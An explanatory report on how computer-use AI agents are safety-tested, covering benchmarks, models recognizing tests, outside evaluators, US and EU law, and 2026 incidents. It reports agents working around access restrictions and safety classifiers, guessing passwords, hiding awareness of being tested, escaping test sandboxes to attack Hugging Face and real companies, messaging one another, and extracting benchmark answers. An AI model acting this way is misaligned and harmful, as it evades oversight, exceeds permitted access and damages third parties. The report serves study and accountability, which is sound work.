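An agent that asks for approval before every message saves its user little time, and people who see too many requests may approve them without reading them. Some capability tests include instructions not to ask for approval, so a developer's capability score and safety rate may come from agents given opposite instructions.

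Other tests measure how an agent reacts to an obstacle. OpenAI put its models in work settings where they had just met a restriction, such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low and the safeguards were off, but Astra's rate was still far above its 3.4% in the workplace test. OpenAI wrote this test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on it.

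Training can teach an agent to get around restrictions. During Fable 5.1's training, some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. The model then used related tricks in environments outside that training. Anthropic checked all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. An early version of Opus 5 had also guessed passwords in internal use, after someone accidentally logged it out of a service.

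Anthropic looks for such behavior partly by monitoring its staff's use of a model. It caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. This rate isn't comparable to OpenAI's 3.4%, because Anthropic measured everyday use and OpenAI chose tasks likely to cause misbehavior.

### What outsiders can learn from a private test

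In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported results from an internal computer-use safety benchmark. Astra caused harmful outcomes in 2.4% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. OpenAI also tested Claude Fable 5.1 (9.5%), Opus 5 (11.5%) and Fable 5 (18.3%). It used a simple harness for all the models and turned off its own products' protections. These include the confirmation policy and Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.

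The gap between Astra and Sol becomes smaller with those protections on. OpenAI doesn't state whether the announcement and the system card use the same tasks, but it notes that its simpler harness can give different error rates from its production setup:

| Source and setup | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, no protections | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.2 |
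| System card, no confirmation policy | 3.4% | 18.8% | 5.5 |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 3.0% | 8.0% | 2.7 |
| Announcement, with Auto-review | 1.8% | 4.3% | 2.4 |

Astra did better in every setup, so it is probably the more careful model on tasks like these. The lower two rows are more relevant to customers than the headline comparison, because OpenAI's products normally have protections on.

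OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke mistakes, so outsiders can't tell how often either agent would cause damage in ordinary work. OpenAI doesn't describe how it selected them. If it chose them partly because its earlier models had failed them, the test would also exaggerate Astra's improvement, because any new model would look better than the old ones on those tasks. Claude models might benefit in the same way.

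Outsiders also can't check whether the grading was fair or whether the tasks resemble Astra's training. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which is desirable, but the gains may be smaller in situations that its training didn't cover. OpenAI acknowledges that each company's computer tools and built-in safeguards still differed, which weakens the comparison with Claude. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the benchmark contains or how many each agent finished, which matters because an agent that gives up early causes little damage.

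Developers have good reasons to keep some safety tests private. A published set of attacks could help attackers, and contamination is as much a risk for safety tests as for capability tests. A developer could still publish the number of tasks, the selection method, the completion rate and a few examples.

### Public safety benchmarks

OS-Harm, released in 2025, runs on OSWorld's virtual machines and divides its 150 tasks among the same three risks: misuse, prompt injection and mistakes by the agent. A judge model grades both safety and task success. The tested models, which included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all complied with many harmful requests, and even simple injected instructions often worked. Those models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents, but anyone can run the same tasks on a new model.

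ST-WebAgentBench tests web agents in business software and attaches rules to each task, such as getting the user's consent before certain actions. Its main measure, "completion under policy", counts a task as completed only if the agent obeyed every rule that applied. For three agents in the original study, this rate averaged less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate.

With this method, an agent can't score well by doing nothing, as it can with OpenAI's rate. But the method combines unfinished tasks and rule violations, which XLANG Lab separates. An agent that finishes 60% of tasks safely and leaves the rest undone gets the same score as one that finishes 60% safely and breaks a rule in the rest. Users would need both the combined rate and the number of violations to tell these agents apart.

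### Models that recognize a test

A safety test is meant to predict how an agent will behave in real use. A model that recognizes the test may be more careful than usual, or less careful because it treats its actions as having no real consequences. OpenAI compares results from recognized tests to those of a contaminated benchmark.

Developers check whether the reasoning a model writes before it acts mentions that the task may be a test. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with new models. Astra's reasoning mentioned this possibility in 9.6% of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work.

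OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, so suspecting a test doesn't seem to explain its better behavior. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

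Anthropic has found direct signs that a model can suspect it is being tested without writing so. Opus 5 wrote less often about being tested than several earlier Claude models did, but researchers who examined its internal activity found cases where it seemed aware of a grader and didn't mention one. In one case, during internal use, it broke a rule about how to fetch web pages, and its internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would view this, even though there was no grader.

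Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Because of those rates and the short testing time, Apollo considered the low rate of bad behavior weak evidence in either direction.

More realistic tests should reduce this problem. OpenAI measured the realism of its replayed coding tasks by showing a judge model pairs of runs, one original and one replayed, and asking which was real. The judge picked Astra's replayed run as the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. Computer-use tests may be harder to disguise, since an agent can see the whole desktop and every web address, including the OSWorld 2.0 addresses that contain a task number.

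## What laws and outside evaluators expect before release

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws on the most capable AI models. These laws deal with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. None of them names OSWorld or any other benchmark, and none requires a developer to publish a computer-use score. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the EU law, does list computer use among the abilities that can contribute to these severe risks.

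A developer could therefore leave OSWorld results out of a system card without breaking any of these laws. Developers include most of the computer-use results in system cards because they have promised to test their models, or because customers and competitors expect the numbers.

### Legal duties

| Law | In effect | What a large developer must publish | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a risk report with each new model | The state attorney general |
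| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus information about its audits | Independent auditors and the state |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Under the Code, summaries of its framework and model reports where these help to reduce risk | The European Commission's AI Office |

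SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the company's internal use of them.

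By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. It can include both in the system card. The developer chooses which tests to run.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A computer-use agent could in principle cause such an incident, since the definition includes cyberattacks and thefts that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But most of the damage that developers look for in computer-use tests, such as a private file sent to the wrong person, is far below this threshold.

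New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text on the New York State Senate website replaces the entire original article. The act's duties are now close to California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

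Illinois goes further than either. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on what the auditor can see and what the developer must publish afterward. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the act, so a clean audit would not mean that anyone had verified the developer's OSWorld score.

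A basic Illinois transparency report covers only the release date, the languages and types of input or output, the intended uses and the general restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Large developers also include their risk assessments. The act encourages but does not require disclosures that match the industry's best practices, so a system card without a step budget or the number of runs could still comply.

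The EU law requires more testing. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The July 2025 Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories have to examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When they look for risks, they should consider a model's ability to use tools and operate user interfaces, which includes computer use. They send a full report on each model to the AI Office, normally by the time of release, but the public may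 see only a summary.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, which have been in force since August 10, 2026. They cover how a developer must give access to its model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine. Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires its approval before a model is released.

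### Developers' commitments and professional norms

Developers were writing safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and to publish their methods. The frameworks mostly set limits for abilities that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, or that could speed up AI research. The developer usually runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed a limit.

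SB 53 gives developers' published frameworks some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still change the framework, but it must publish any major change within 30 days and give its reasons. The law could also encourage developers to promise less, because vague promises are hard to break.

No regulator enforces professional norms, so a developer that ignores one usually risks only its reputation. These norms include following the reporting standards described earlier, disclosing who paid for a test, and warning an organization about a security flaw before publishing it. Developers usually publish benchmark scores on launch day, when customers are comparing products, and leave benchmark maintainers, rival companies and readers to check them.

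### How an outside evaluation works

The Code is stricter about outside testing than the state laws that already apply. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company looked for evaluators early and could not find any. California requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but the developer may use none if its own framework allows that.

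Before an outside evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on what the evaluator can see. An evaluator who can only send requests to a model learns what it does but often not why. One who also has the full trajectories and the model's written reasoning can check whether an agent knowingly broke a rule. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic planned to give METR, an independent evaluation organization, all the transcripts from three security incidents and the ability to run the models involved.

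Access to the whole product matters when testing computer-use agents, because a weakness may lie in the software around the model. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The center attacked the released product and found two new flaws that a test of the model alone would have missed. An attacker who combined them with a way to hijack the agent could control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

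Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model, because its final version may exist for only a few weeks before launch. Apollo Research had little time to test GPT-6 Astra, for example. Long tasks make the problem worse. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take about 40 minutes each, so running them all five times takes about 360 hours of agent time, although an evaluator with enough computers can run many tasks at once.

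The developer and the evaluator must also decide which safeguards stay on. The developer can provide the product as customers get it, the model without the surrounding filters and monitoring, or a "helpful-only" version with its safety training removed as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate at which OpenAI's models compromised infrastructure during a cybersecurity test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the ChatGPT harness and system prompt. Tests without safeguards are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary customers will experience.

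An outside evaluator needs the right to publish its findings. If the developer can edit or block a report, readers can't tell whether a missing result was unimportant or embarrassing. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, investigated OpenAI's July incident and published their own report on the same day as the company's. Even an evaluator with full publication rights may soften its criticism, because it will need the developer's cooperation to test the next model.

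### Containing the tests

An agent can harm outsiders during a test. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped during cybersecurity tests and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems, belonging to a total of three organizations. Both companies were testing hacking skills, and neither incident came from a GUI benchmark.

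OpenAI's test computers had no open internet connection, but they could reach a service for installing software. Agents found flaws in that service, used it to get online and left messages in it for one another. In Anthropic's test, Claude already had internet access because Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open through a misunderstanding, although the prompt stated that there was none.

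Claude mistook most of the real systems it found for part of the exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It realized the system was real and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had recognized that this would be wrong on the real internet, but decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was 2026. An unreleased model stopped when it realized its target was real, but only after scanning about 9,000 others and breaking into one.

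Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. This describes most of the runs reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued. Mythos 5 also shows the danger of a model being too ready to believe it is in a test.

Faulty benchmark tasks probably contributed to the OpenAI incident. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The original OSWorld gives agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible. Without that credit, an agent may spend a large reasoning budget on methods nobody wants it to use. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping or asking when a task is broken.

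The laws contain little about how to isolate a test. A framework under SB 53 must cover the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers, but the developer decides what precautions to take. The more specific rules are the companies' own:

- **OpenAI** now monitors the written reasoning in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a severe alert goes off, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also separating risky runs from the internet so that one flaw is not enough to get out.
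- **Anthropic** has committed to more monitoring of its test transcripts and stricter checks on the companies that build its test environments. It argues that a test environment increasingly needs the same security as any other system that runs its models.

Monitoring might have prevented the worst of the OpenAI incident. OpenAI already had monitors for written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

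Some benchmarks for computer-use agents need the live web, so they cannot run on a sealed network. Evaluators can still limit which sites the agent can open, use accounts that hold no real data or money, and tell the agent plainly which systems are real. Anthropic thinks a clearer prompt about what was in scope would probably have prevented its own incidents.

### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

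The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By mid-October, it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes. In its requests to developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

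Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

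The companies' best defense may be that the AI Act does not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides from an earlier Euronews article. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exclusion is clear and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the start of its use on the market. An unnamed Commission official agrees that the AI Office won't police the testing phase, but argues that the act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

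Scannell seems to have the stronger argument for a model that has never gone on sale. The exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, and no provision in the act counts an accident as a release. The exception for testing in real-world conditions was probably meant for planned trials, so it could matter more for an evaluator who deliberately sends an unreleased agent to live websites.

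The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on the developer's other duties. A company that already sells a model with systemic risk must assess the risks of developing it as well as the risks of its use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption is also harder to apply to models that were already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident, although an unreleased model caused most of the damage. OpenAI had launched Sol by July 24, so the exact dates of the launch and the incident could matter. A court might still treat a hacking test as research even if customers could already use the model.

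If the AI Act doesn't apply, other laws still might. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

### When a developer must report an escape

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay but is not entirely clear about how serious they must be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required this report but may not require reports of similar incidents in the future. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

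The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for most other harm. The first report can be incomplete, since the duty, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is "to report what is known". Later reports may have to include data on near misses that seem connected to the incident.

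California defines a critical safety incident more narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers may therefore not have to report an agent that steals passwords and data without injuring anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to argue for stronger duties to share information.

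### What to publish and what to keep private

The summer's events are good evidence for publishing incidents. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three of its own incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the first two affected organizations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, those break-ins might have stayed unknown for much longer.

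Other incidents may be unknown. The European Commission convened its scientific panel of independent experts on October 9 to discuss models that escape control. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts were concerned that many incidents go unreported. Publishing failures also exposes a developer to a risk that staying silent avoids, since both companies now face a possible EU investigation partly over events they disclosed.

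The same events also support keeping benchmark tasks and answers private. After getting online, some of OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper and its public code. Most found a way to derive the correct answers from the code. They also learned that the public version of the grader checks how an agent reached its answer, so many kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

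Keeping test tasks private offers limited protection, because an agent that can break into a server can also steal the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

Security is a good reason to withhold some records for a time, since a transcript can contain working passwords and attack instructions. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organizations that Claude had attacked. But without the other transcripts, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the models knew, which is central to its argument that the incidents were mainly operational failures. METR's planned review would help with this.

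Commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess because a developer may want to stop rivals from copying an expensive private test, or it may want to hide a poor result. SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, the state's public report on safety incidents must not reveal a developer's trade secrets or endanger its cybersecurity, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

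These reasons apply to tasks, answer keys, working attacks and the names of victims, but hardly to the basic details of a run, such as the number of tasks and the step budget, which are of almost no use to an attacker. To protect the sensitive material, a developer can give the full record to an auditor or regulator and publish only a summary. The public then has to trust the reviewer, so the summary should at least name the reviewer, describe what they saw and disclose who paid them.
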